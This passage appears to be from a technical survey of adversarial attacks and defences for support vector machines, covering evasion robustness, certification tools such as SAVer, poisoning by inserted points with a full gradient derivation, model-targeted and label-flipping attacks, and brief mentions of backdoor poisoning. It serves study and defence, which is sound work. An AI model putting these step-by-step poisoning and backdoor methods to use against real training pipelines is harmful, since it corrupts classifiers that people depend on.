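A classifier in which most weights are zero uses little memory and is easy to explain to a user, but an attacker can evade it by changing a few features. Sec-SVM gives similar weights to many features, including redundant ones. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sparsity and security.

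Whether sparse or even weights are more secure depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. The earlier filter, with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, is as even as possible. The sparsest classifier with the same ‖w‖₂ has a single weight of 1, so lowering its score by 1 takes a change of 1 in that feature, whichever norm limits the attacker. Lowering the even filter's score by 1 takes a shift of only 0.01 in every feature, but those shifts add up to 100. The even filter is therefore a hundred times harder to evade when the total change is limited, and a hundred times easier when only the change to each feature is limited.

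Xu and colleagues' theorem gives the same result. The penalty on ‖w‖₁, which designers often use to obtain sparse weights, is the correct defence against small changes to every feature. Sec-SVM's limits act much like an additional penalty on ‖w‖_∞, which is the correct defence against a few large changes. Even weights therefore suit Android apps with binary features, but they are a poor choice for sensor readings or images that an attacker can alter slightly everywhere.

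### Enclosing the legitimate data

A kernel SVM doesn't have a separate weight for each original feature, so weight limits like Sec-SVM's don't apply to it directly. Demontis and colleagues suggest mapping the inputs approximately into the kernel's space and training a linear classifier there. The limits would then apply to the weights of the mapped features, and it isn't obvious how much that would restrict an attacker who edits the original features.

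In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) found that the choice of kernel is crucial to security against evasion. Varying some of the kernel's parameters and penalizing one kind of error more heavily than the other can further improve security, because the accepted region then fits more tightly around the legitimate data. They report that experiments on spam and PDF malware support this analysis.

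The one-dimensional RBF example from the previous section shows how unequal error penalties can have this effect. There, training could return a negative offset b, which let an attacker evade detection by moving away from the data. If the designer doubles C for the malicious example only, the optimality conditions fix b at 0.135. The score then tends to 0.135 far from the data, so the SVM flags everything there. It accepts only inputs between about −3.0 and −0.11, an interval around the legitimate example.

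An attacker who starts at x = 3 can no longer evade detection by moving right, but can still reach the accepted region by moving 3.11 to the left. The drawback is that the SVM now raises a false alarm on any legitimate input that looks unlike the training data.

### Lower bounds on the change an attacker needs

Training an SVM to resist attacks doesn't show how well it resists them. A certificate for a single prediction is a proof that no change to the input within a stated distance can alter that prediction. For linear SVMs, the formula for an input's distance to the decision boundary gives exact certificates. For kernel SVMs, researchers usually settle for a lower bound on that distance.

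The crudest bound comes from the norm of w in the space to which the kernel maps the inputs. If Φ is the mapping, the score changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖. For the RBF kernel, the second factor is

√(2 − 2 exp(−γ‖δ‖²))

and one can compute ‖w‖ from the coefficients and kernel values. Xu and colleagues used this relationship to extend their theory to kernels. They proved that penalising ‖w‖ protects against disturbances in the mapped space and that, under weak conditions, this also gives protection in the original one. With an RBF kernel the mapped training data are always separable, so the penalty is only an upper limit on the extra loss. The bound also tends to be pessimistic because it allows for disturbances in the mapped space that no real input can produce.

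Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived bounds for individual inputs, including some for kernel classifiers. They call these the first formal guarantees on a classifier's robustness, although the distance formula for linear classifiers is older. The bounds depend on how steep the score is near the input. If the score at x is g(x) > 0 and its slope is at most L within a distance R of x, then no change smaller than both R and g(x)/L can make the score negative. Trying different values of R gives the best bound, because a larger R covers more changes but may include steeper parts of the score.

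This also suggests a way to train. Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, that discourages the differences between class scores from changing steeply as the input changes. They report that it made kernel methods and neural networks more robust with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Checking a whole region at once

In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella describe SAVer, a program that tries to certify the predictions of SVMs with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that computes with sets of values instead of single ones. For a budget that limits the largest change to any feature, the simplest version works as follows:

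1. Replace each feature of the input with the interval of values the attacker can give it.
2. For every training point with a non-zero coefficient, compute an interval that contains every possible value of its kernel term.
3. Multiply these intervals by their coefficients and add them up, together with the offset, to get an interval for the score.
4. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the answer is "don't know".

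The intervals may include values that no real input produces, but they never leave out a possible value, so a certificate is always correct. A "don't know" can mean either that an evading input exists or that the interval is too wide. If SAVer certifies 80% of the test inputs, the SVM is robust on at least 80% of them, and the other 20% remain undecided.

The one-dimensional SVM with b = 0 is simple enough to compare these methods with the truth. The entries give the distance below which each method can certify the prediction:

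| | Input at x = 0.5 | Input at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of w in the mapped space | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Steepest slope nearby | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Intervals | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Evasion found by plain gradient descent | 0.50 | none |

At x = 0.5, every method comes close to the true distance. At x = 3, the score is low and rises before falling towards the boundary. The norm and slope bounds ignore the direction of the change, so they allow for a fall where the score actually rises. The intervals do better but treat the two kernel terms separately, as if the input could be near the legitimate example in one term and far from the malicious example in the other. For changes between 1 and 3, no certificate applies and plain descent finds no evasion, so these methods can't determine whether one exists.

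### Keeping track of shared features

Interval arithmetic treats each term separately, which makes its bounds looser when there are many features and training points. If x lies between −c and c, it puts x − x between −2c and 2c, although x − x is always 0, because it doesn't account for both terms containing the same x. In a kernel SVM, every feature appears once for each support vector, so these overestimates can build up.

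Ranzato and Zanella's example has two features, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. The input is (5, 1), and the attacker can change each feature by up to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the score between −9.23 and 12.74, a range that includes both signs, so it can't prove that the predicted class stays the same.

SAVer can instead write the features as x₁ = 5 + ε₁ and x₂ = 1 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ may take any value from −1 to 1. The same two symbols appear in all four kernel terms, so changes that raise one term and lower another can cancel. For example, the inner product with the support vector (8, 7) is 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂. Its square contains products of the symbols, which SAVer replaces with a constant and an error term:

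2322 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + 112ε_r

Here ε_r also ranges from −1 to 1 and covers everything the approximation leaves out. The four terms add up to a score between 0.20 and 3.07, so this more precise calculation certifies the prediction without any change to the classifier.

SAVer collects all the approximation errors in a single term, which loses some precision but keeps each expression the same length. A separate error symbol for every support vector would make the calculation slow, since a large SVM can have tens of thousands of support vectors. Ranzato and Zanella also explain how to round the ends of an interval outwards, because a computer's ordinary rounding could otherwise produce a false certificate.

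For a linear SVM with two classes, plain intervals are exact if the program works with w directly, because each feature then appears only once. If certification fails, an evading input exists. This no longer holds with more than two classes, even if every two-class comparison is exact. One common method trains an SVM for each pair of classes and picks the class that wins the most comparisons. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and a region containing two inputs, in which the first class wins on both with three votes. The fifth class gets two votes on each input, but from different pairs. SAVer only records which class can win each pair, so it has to allow for the fifth class winning all four of its comparisons on the same input, and can't certify the result.

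Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. They report that it was fast and certified a significantly higher share of SVM predictions than DeepPoly, a similar verifier, did of neural network predictions. Both the classifiers and the verifiers differed, so DeepPoly may have certified fewer predictions because the networks were easier to evade or because its approximations were looser.

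*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* bounds the score differently. The attacker's search for the lowest score is a minimisation problem, and its Lagrangian dual gives a value that can't exceed the true minimum. If this value is positive for a malicious input, no permitted change can evade the SVM. A negative value is again inconclusive, because it may lie well below the lowest score an attacker can reach.

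*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives a guarantee for kernel classifiers trained after adversarial pruning, which removes training points that lie too close to the other class. Under certain conditions, as the training set grows without limit, these classifiers approach the best one that is robust within a chosen distance. A designer with a finite training set would still need a verifier to certify a particular prediction.

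### Kernel machines and neural networks in 2026

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel classifiers with neural networks under stronger attacks than most earlier work on SVMs had used. For each attack budget, they ran two gradient attacks, one with an adaptive step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. On several sets of small images, SVMs with an RBF or Laplacian kernel (the Laplacian fades with distance instead of squared distance) kept more of their accuracy than ordinarily trained neural networks. Without an attack, the Laplacian SVM was also 0.6 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

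Adversarial training, in which the designer trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced or reversed this advantage in some cases. The results also depended heavily on the loss function. These are the accuracies on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 40 of 255 grey levels:

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| RBF kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
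| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| RBF kernel, hinge loss (SVM) | 16.2% |
| RBF kernel, squared loss | 12.5% |

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y g(x))), is smooth and similar to the hinge loss. All three kernel classifiers compute their scores with the same kind of formula and differ only in the coefficients and kernel settings produced by training and tuning. A gap of 57 percentage points between two of them could mean that one is more robust, or that the attacks get stuck on its score.

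Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with an attack that estimates the slope from the scores of nearby inputs. They found masking in one approximation of the Laplacian kernel, but not in the kernel classifiers above. This check is useful when the computed gradient is misleading, but less so when the score itself slopes the wrong way, as at x = 3 in the one-dimensional example, because the attack still follows the slope.

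Yadav and colleagues also found that narrower kernels were more robust, a pattern Han and Rubinstein had traced to attacks getting stuck in flat regions. They acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this is unlikely because kernel scores should be smooth. They provide no certificates, so a better attack could still lower the 73.4%.

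Yadav and colleagues also developed a way to train kernel classifiers to resist altered inputs. For two classes, it adds a penalty to the loss at each training point, proportional to the attack budget and to the slope of the score there. The loss and the kernel must both be twice differentiable. This rules out the hinge loss, which has a kink, so they used logistic loss with an RBF kernel. When they compared the smallest changes to individual images that fooled each model, the resulting classifier was the most robust, but it had the lowest accuracy of all the models on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images. The penalty uses the slope only at the training points, and the score can become much steeper a short distance away, so a designer would still have to check each prediction with a certificate.

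## Poisoning an SVM by inserting training points

An attacker who inserts a training point has to work out how the SVM will change in response. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to calculate this in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attack is a bilevel optimisation, with one problem nested inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker fixes a label y_c, then moves the point x_c to raise the hinge loss on a validation set. In the inner problem, the designer trains an SVM on the clean data plus that point.

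With two features, the attacker can try every position on a grid for the inserted point, but 784 pixels give too many positions to try. He then needs the gradient of the validation loss, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. The gradient has to account for the SVM being retrained with the inserted point.

### Deriving the gradient

Let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let mᵢ be the amount by which a point clears the edge of its margin:

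mᵢ = yᵢ g(xᵢ) − 1 = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ αⱼ + yᵢ b − 1

At the SVM's optimum, mᵢ is zero for margin vectors, negative for error vectors and positive for reserve vectors, and Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ = 0. The attacker wants to maximise

L = Σₖ max(0, −mₖ)

where k runs over the validation points. The derivation has four steps.

1. **Hold the groups fixed.** Suppose x_c moves so little that every training point stays in its group. The coefficients of reserve vectors stay at 0 and those of error vectors stay at C, so only b and the margin vectors' coefficients can change. The simplest case is an inserted point that is itself an error vector, since its coefficient α_c then stays at C.

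2. **Differentiate the conditions.** The margin vectors must stay on the edge of the margin, and the coefficients must still balance. Let s stand for the set of margin vectors and d for the change caused by a tiny move in one feature of x_c. Then

   Q_ss dα_s + y_s db + α_c dQ_sc = 0

   y_sᵀ dα_s = 0

3. **Solve for the response.** These are linear equations, with as many equations as unknowns. Writing v = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s and ζ = y_sᵀ v, the solution is

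   db = −(α_c/ζ) vᵀ dQ_sc

   dα_s = −(α_c/ζ)(ζ Q_ss⁻¹ − v vᵀ) dQ_sc

4. **Substitute into the loss.** Each mₖ changes by Q_ks dα_s + yₖ db + α_c dQ_kc, so

   dL = −α_c Σₖ (Mₖ dQ_sc + dQ_kc)

   where Mₖ = −(1/ζ)[Q_ks(ζ Q_ss⁻¹ − v vᵀ) + yₖ vᵀ], and the sum covers only the validation points with a positive loss.

The term dQ_kc is the direct effect. The inserted point contributes to the score of every validation point through the kernel, and this contribution changes as the inserted point moves. The term Mₖ dQ_sc is the indirect effect, which comes from the margin vectors' coefficients and the offset adjusting to keep the SVM optimal. (The published formula lacks the leading minus sign that the definition of L requires. Without it, the attacker would move the point in the direction that lowers the loss.)

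Both effects are multiplied by α_c. If the inserted point becomes a reserve vector, α_c is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack stops. The attacker therefore needs to start with a point that fits its label badly.

The position of x_c enters the formula only through kernel values, so the attacker needs only the kernel's derivative, as in evasion. He never has to construct a point in the space to which the kernel maps the inputs. Some earlier attacks on kernel methods did, but such a point may not correspond to any real input.

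The full attack goes as follows:

1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and give the copy the other label.
2. Retrain the SVM with the copy included. The incremental procedure of Cauwenberghs and Poggio makes this cheaper than training from scratch.
3. Compute the gradient and move the copy a small, fixed distance along it.
4. If the copy has left the permitted range of feature values, move it back to the edge.
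5. Repeat from step 2 until the validation loss stops rising appreciably.

The steps have to be small because the formula is valid only while no training point changes group. Finding the longest safe step is difficult in general, and trying several lengths would mean retraining the SVM after large moves, which can take a lot of computation.

### An example with two features

Suppose the training data consist of ten malicious examples at (1, 0), ten legitimate ones at (−1, 0) and one more malicious example at (3, 0). With C = 1, the score is g(x) = x₁, so the second feature has no weight.

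The attacker copies the example at (3, 0) and labels the copy legitimate. The copy becomes an error vector, but the margin vectors' coefficients adjust so that the score is still x₁. If the attacker moves the copy up to (3, q), the score becomes x₁ − q x₂ and the boundary tilts.

A malicious validation input at (0.5, 1) has a score of 0.5 on the clean SVM. Moving the inserted point up lowers this score by the distance moved. The effect is entirely direct, because every margin vector is zero in the second feature and can't counteract the change. Moving the inserted point to the right would directly lower the score by half the distance moved, but the margin vectors' coefficients would grow and cancel this exactly. The gradient therefore points straight up.

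At q = 2, the validation score is down to −1.5, and the inserted point reaches the edge of its own margin and becomes a margin vector. If the attacker moves it higher, the SVM can fit it with less tilt, and the score becomes x₁ − (4/q) x₂. At q = 4 the validation score has risen to −0.5, whereas extrapolating from the gradient at q = 1 would give −3.5. An attacker who takes large steps can therefore overshoot the best position.

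A single inserted point has so much influence here because nothing else in the training data constrains the second feature.

### One digit among a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov first tested the attack on two Gaussian distributions with centres at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) and a variance of 0.6 in each direction. They drew 25 training points and 500 validation points from each distribution. To see the whole error surface, they moved one extra training point through a square from −5 to 5, retrained the SVM at each position, and measured its hinge loss and error on the validation set. The two measures agreed well, which supports using the hinge loss as a stand-in for the error.

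With a linear kernel, the loss had no upper limit as the inserted point moved outwards. When the point was confined to a box from −4 to 4, the attack ended in a corner. With an RBF kernel, the attack reached a local maximum of the loss, where the classification error was also the highest in the box. The results differed because the RBF kernel limits how much any one training point can contribute to the score.

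The second experiment used MNIST digits and a linear SVM with C = 1. The task was to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. One inserted image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack blurred the image towards the class of its false label. For example, the bottom of a seven became straighter, like a one, and a four gained a rounded smudge around its edge.

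The error at the start of each search is the effect of inserting a copied image with the wrong label. The optimised images increased the error much more.

This is the best-of-five result mentioned earlier. It is a fair demonstration of possible damage, since an attacker can also restart his search, but it isn't typical. Without restarts, he needed an average of 4% to 6% of the training data across many random training sets, and the results varied widely. The one-point figure is nevertheless better known. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, cites it as evidence that SVMs are highly vulnerable.

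The attack also raised the validation error more than the test error. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attribute this to the small validation set. The attacker had also tuned the image on that set, so some of the damage would probably not carry over to new images.

### What the attack assumes

The attacker chooses the label of the inserted point, which he often can't do in practice. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call this an important practical limitation. A spammer can send any message he likes to a filter that learns from its users, but the users decide whether to mark it as spam. He would have to find a message that does damage and also gets the label he needs.

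He also knows the training data, the kernel and the value of C. They suggest he could collect similar data and compute the attack on that instead, but they didn't test this, and Biggio and colleagues again left it to future work in their 2014 chapter.

With only 100 training images of 784 pixels each, many directions in the feature space have few examples to constrain the boundary, like the second feature in the example above. A larger training set would probably leave fewer such directions, even if the attacker controlled the same share of the data.

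The search can also miss the most damaging attack, because it may stop at a local maximum and it optimises one point at a time. The worst-case error on these small data sets may therefore be higher than the measured error. The experiments also don't show how much damage an attacker could do with a large data set.

### Replacing the inner problem with its conditions

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) generalised the nested problem. The attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which is low if the trained classifier suits him, and an effort, which grows with the changes he makes to the data. Nested problems are NP-hard in general, but if the inner problem is convex and well behaved, the attacker can replace it with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions. This leaves a single constrained problem, and he can follow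 its gradient while changing many training points at once. The method also applies to logistic and linear regression.

The SVM experiment used 1,600 wines, each described by 11 features and labelled by whether its quality score exceeded a threshold. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that mattered. He couldn't add wines or change labels, but he could alter the features of every wine in the training set. The attack brought the SVM's weights to his target with an effort of 370. A simpler method, which moved each wine to the nearest point where the target classifier had zero loss on it, needed an effort of 515.

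Mei and Zhu don't report the test error, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the attack did. Editing a whole training set also requires far more access than inserting points. Their gradient is simpler than the one above because it treats the coefficients as fixed, which leaves out the margin vectors' response. In the two-feature example, this shortcut would wrongly imply that moving the inserted point to the right changes the boundary. Even with the shortcut, the attack reached its target on the wine data.

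### Steering the SVM towards a chosen classifier

Mei and Zhu state that their SVM attack is a convex problem, which would rule out inferior local optima. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, nevertheless count it among the gradient methods that get stuck in them. Their own attack avoids following the validation loss uphill. The attacker first picks a target classifier that does what he wants, and then adds points as follows:

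1. Train the SVM on the clean data and the points inserted so far.
2. Find the permitted input and label for which the current SVM's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Insert that point and repeat.

The target classifier fits each new point better than the current SVM does, so retraining moves the SVM towards the target. The largest remaining difference in loss also measures how far the SVM is from the target. Suya and colleagues proved that, for convex losses with suitable regularisation, this distance shrinks towards zero at a rate of about log T / T, where T is the number of inserted points. The target must be attainable, meaning that some set of training data would produce it.

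They also derived a minimum number of points for reaching a given target. Training returns the target only if no other classifier has a lower total loss on the clean and inserted data together. Let L be the total loss on the clean data and ℓ the loss on one point. Leaving out the regularisation terms, the number of inserted points must be at least

[L(target) − L(other)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(other; x, y) − ℓ(target; x, y)]

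for every other classifier that the clean data favour. The numerator is the target's disadvantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one inserted point can do to make up for it.

The attack on a linear SVM was tested on all the ones and sevens in MNIST (13,007 training images) and on Dogfish (1,800 training images, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network). SVMs trained on clean data had test errors of 1.1% on the MNIST digits and 1.5% on Dogfish.

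| Data set | Target's test error | Points inserted | Relative to clean training set | Minimum number of points | Test error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 6.0% | 1,737 | 13% | 874 | 5.4% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 11.2% | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 9.8% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 16.7% | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 | 14.1% |
| Dogfish | 10.7% | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 10.2% |
| Dogfish | 21.7% | 89 | 4.9% | 45 | 18.0% |
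| Dogfish | 32.8% | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 28.3% |

The minimum is the number of points needed to get close to the classifier that the attack produced. A different classifier with the same test error might need fewer, so a designer can't conclude from the third row that 4,000 points are too few to cause 14.1% error. Suya and colleagues chose their target classifiers with a heuristic and left the search for better targets to future work.

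At a fixed budget, the damage depends heavily on the choice of target. When the attack aimed for the 16.7% target, the SVM's error was still only 1.9% after about 2,480 insertions. Aiming for the easier 6.0% target produced an error of 5.4% with 1,737 insertions. A security evaluation curve for this attack should therefore use the most damaging target at each budget, instead of following a single run.

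Suya and colleagues compared their attack with Koh and colleagues' 2018 KKT attack, which tries to reach the target using copies of two distinct points, one per class. The two attacks did about equally well in the experiments above, but the new attack was better at making the SVM fail on a chosen group of people. On Adult, a data set for predicting whether someone has a high income, it inserted 1,866 points into a training set of 15,682. The SVM's accuracy on one cluster of low-income people fell from 100% to 0.5%, compared with 15.4% under the KKT attack. The calculated minimum for this target was 1,667 points, so a more efficient attack could have saved few points.

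*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) later derived an easily computed threshold for the share of inserted data that any attack needs to make training produce a given classifier. This threshold, too, is specific to the target classifier, so the attacker still has to choose a target.

### Poisoning without the nested problem

In the 2012 attack, the attacker retrains the SVM after every small step. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether linear classifiers require so much work. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places each inserted point where examples of one class are most common and gives it the label of the other class. It finds these places with a kernel density estimate, like the mimicry term in evasion. The attacker needs some data from the same source, but not the training set or the SVM's parameters, and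 never trains a classifier.

To speed up the search, the attacker makes each inserted image a weighted combination of a few existing images and optimises only the weights. About 15 images were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. This reduces the number of variables from 784 to 15 for MNIST and from 3,072 to 30 for CIFAR-10.

Cinà and colleagues compared BetaPoisoning with the 2012 attack on linear SVMs. They used 400 training images for the MNIST digit pairs 4–0 and 9–8, and 300 for the CIFAR-10 pairs frog–ship and horse–ship. Poisoned images made up as much as 20% of the training data. BetaPoisoning reduced accuracy about as much as the 2012 attack when C was 1, and more when C was 100. Both attacks did more damage at the higher value of C, which gives training errors more weight. With C = 1, BetaPoisoning took 11 seconds to create 100 poisoned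 images for the pair 4–0, while the 2012 attack took 123 seconds.

This result is better evidence that the 2012 search was weak than that the new one is strong. The older attack follows a gradient to a local maximum and adds points one by one, although Cinà and colleagues describe it as solving the nested problem exactly. If a method that ignores the classifier does as much damage, the older attack probably fell well short of the worst case, and the new one may too.

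The heuristic can also fail where the nested attack succeeds. In the two-feature example, malicious inputs are most common at (1, 0). An attacker could insert nine points there labeled "legitimate" without changing the score from x₁, while a single point at (3, 2) tilts the boundary steeply. Real data are less regular than this example, and dense regions were good targets in the experiments.

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies defences against this attack and attributes the appeal of heuristics partly to the amount of computation nested optimisation requires. Designers can also try to remove suspicious points before training (sanitisation), but some attackers design their points to survive it.

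### Why the damage varies between data sets

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticised earlier evaluations for using very small data sets with no competing attacks, or for inserting points that no valid input could produce. They ran four of the strongest attacks, including the KKT attack and their own model-targeted attack, on linear SVMs without any defence. The attacker could insert points equal to 3% of the clean training set. These are the increases in test error under the most damaging of the four:

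| Data set | Increase in test error |
|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 and 6–9 | less than 4 percentage points |
| Dogfish | about 9 percentage points |
| Enron emails | more than 30 percentage points |

The attacks usually did similar damage on the same data set, so the data set mattered more than the choice of attack. The clean error rate didn't explain why the damage varied between data sets. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary lowered the clean error, but the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points.

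The result for MNIST 1–7 also shows that the 2012 figure isn't a general estimate of what one inserted point, or 1% of the data, can do to an SVM. With thousands of training images instead of 100, the strongest attacks available in 2023 did much less damage to the same task with 3% contamination than one well-chosen image had done in the small sample. The settings differed in other ways, including the regularisation, so sample size may not account for the whole difference.

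To find out whether some data sets are inherently hard to poison, Suya and colleagues analysed the best possible attack on simple Gaussian distributions. A linear classifier resists insertion well if the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can choose points only from a small region. The spread that matters is along the direction that separates the classes. If the permitted region is short in this direction, the attacker can't put a point far on the wrong side, which limits the loss it can cause. These properties largely matched the pattern across the real data sets. The low figure for MNIST still comes from particular attacks, and a better attack could raise it.

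### Searching for the best attack

Recent work has tried to solve the nested problem to its global optimum. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) considers data in which some features are categories, such as a person's occupation, so the attacker has to make both yes-or-no and continuous choices. The method replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions and derives bounds on the inner variables, because general-purpose solvers can perform very poorly when variables are unbounded. However, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) reports that only toy examples could be solved to the global optimum, and that larger ones required a heuristic.

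Costa and colleagues studied logistic regression, whose smooth loss gives an optimality condition that is easier to handle than an SVM's, which splits the training points into three groups. In their problem, the attacker inserts a fixed number of points with fixed labels to maximise the loss on the clean training data. They rewrote this problem so that its only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables. A solver can then divide the possible attacks into smaller and smaller regions and compute an upper bound on the loss in each region.

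Such a solver reports the damage of the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage of any attack the model allows. When the two numbers are equal, the attack is optimal. In tests on eight data sets, attacks found by local search reduced predictive performance on most of them. The new formulation gave much tighter upper bounds than the direct one within the same time limit, but proving that an attack was optimal remained difficult.

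An attacker can also insert training points to plant a backdoor, then trigger it later by adding a particular patch to a test input. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one inserted point is enough to do this to a linear classifier trained with a regularised hinge loss, the loss an SVM uses. This attack requires altering both training and test data, so the result doesn't establish how much one point can raise the error on unaltered inputs.

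## Poisoning an SVM by flipping training labels

Some attackers can change the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. Users of a spam filter choose which messages to report as spam, and crowd workers label inputs that someone else chose. Xiao and colleagues also mention crowdturfing sites, where customers pay people to spread spam on social networks. Detectors of these campaigns learn from data from the sites, which the sites' operators can falsify.

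An attacker who controls only the labels can do serious damage. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) discusses FLIP, an attack on neural networks that plants a backdoor by changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The backdoor works on 99.7% of test images that carry the trigger, and the network loses only about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. Inspecting the training images doesn't reveal the attack, because the attacker leaves them unchanged. The attacks on SVMs have the cruder aim of raising the error on all inputs.

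### Choosing the labels

Let y be the true labels of the training set. The attacker replaces them with labels z, at most L of which differ from y, and the designer trains an SVM with score g_z on the result. Xiao and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

maximise ½‖w_z‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g_z(xᵢ))

The SVM learns from the tampered labels z, but the sum measures its loss on the true labels y. The attacker would prefer to maximise the error on future inputs. He doesn't know their distribution, so he uses the training inputs with their true labels as a stand-in.

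In the toy filter that counts suspicious words, the legitimate emails have 0 and 2 such words and the spam messages have 4 and 6. Suppose the attacker may flip one label. Relabelling the four-word message moves the boundary from 3 to 5, and the filter misses half the spam. Relabelling the six-word message makes it miss all the spam, as the first section showed. Similarly, relabelling the legitimate email with two suspicious words makes the filter block half the legitimate email, and relabelling the one with none makes it block all of it. The two most damaging flips are therefore of the reserve vectors, the emails with 0 and 6 suspicious words.

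An attacker who flips 20 of 200 training labels can choose from about 1.6 × 10²⁷ sets of labels, and testing each would require training another SVM. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so Xiao and colleagues developed four heuristics.

The first, alfa, looks for labels that the new SVM fits well and the original SVM fits badly. It gives each training point a number qᵢ between 0 and 1 for how far its label has flipped, with a total of at most L, and then alternates between two steps:

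1. Keep the new SVM fixed and choose the best qᵢ, which is a linear program.
2. Keep the qᵢ fixed and train the SVM, giving each point's original label a weight of 1 − qᵢ and its flipped label a weight of qᵢ. This is a quadratic program.

Once neither step changes anything, alfa flips the L labels with the largest qᵢ. Allowing fractional qᵢ doesn't change the best value the first step can reach, because some best solution always sets L of the qᵢ to 1 and the rest to 0. In the first round, these L points are the ones that the original SVM classifies most confidently. Later rounds can replace them, but the search may still stop at a set of flips that isn't the best, because neither step alone can improve it.

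The second heuristic, alfa-cr, treats labels as continuous, so a label can move gradually from +1 towards −1. The attacker can then follow the gradient of his objective, which he computes with the same kind of calculation as for an inserted point. At regular intervals he converts the result back into real labels by flipping the one label that has moved farthest, then the two that have moved farthest, and so on up to L.

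The third, alfa-tilt, tries to rotate the boundary as far as possible. Under the assumption that the data are spread evenly through the feature space, an SVM's robustness to flips is related to the angle between its old and new weight vectors. The attacker ranks the training points by

αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂rᵢ

and flips the L points with the lowest values. Here sᵢ measures how far a point lies on the correct side of the trained boundary, and rᵢ does the same for a boundary drawn at random. The first term is 0 for reserve vectors and 1 for error vectors. With both β at 0.1, the ranking therefore favours reserve vectors, especially those far from the boundary. The random boundary coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they push the SVM to turn in one direction. The attacker tries many random boundaries and keeps the flips that produce the largest rotation. (The published formula maximises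 the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest rotation. The stated aim requires minimising it.) The angle doesn't depend on the offset b, so alfa-tilt ignores damage from shifting the boundary without turning it.

The last heuristic, correlated clusters, starts from several random single flips and grows them into larger sets. It retrains the SVM after each candidate change to measure the error, then extends the most damaging sets and drops the least damaging. If a set exceeds L flips, the attacker undoes one. The retraining makes this method much slower than the others.

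### Twenty flips among two hundred labels

Xiao and colleagues first tested the attacks on two artificial data sets, each with two features. A straight line separates the classes in one set and a parabola in the other. They trained on 200 points with C = 1 and γ = 0.5, flipped 20 labels, and measured the error on 800 other points. For comparison, they separately flipped the labels of the 20 points farthest from the boundary, the 20 nearest to it, and the most damaging of ten random sets.

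| Method of choosing flips | Linear SVM, straight line | RBF SVM, straight line | RBF SVM, parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.25% | 2.25% | 2.50% |
| alfa | 4.88% | 10.38% | 14.63% |
| alfa-cr | 8.00% | 14.50% | 13.13% |
| alfa-tilt | 5.13% | 16.38% | 8.63% |
| Correlated clusters | 10.00% | 11.88% | 21.75% |
| Farthest | 4.88% | 2.38% | 2.88% |
| Nearest | 4.13% | 6.25% | 6.00% |
| Random, best of ten | 5.50% | 5.50% | 5.88% |

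A linear SVM can't fit the parabola, so it misclassified 25.5% of those points even without an attack. No attack raised this above 27.5%.

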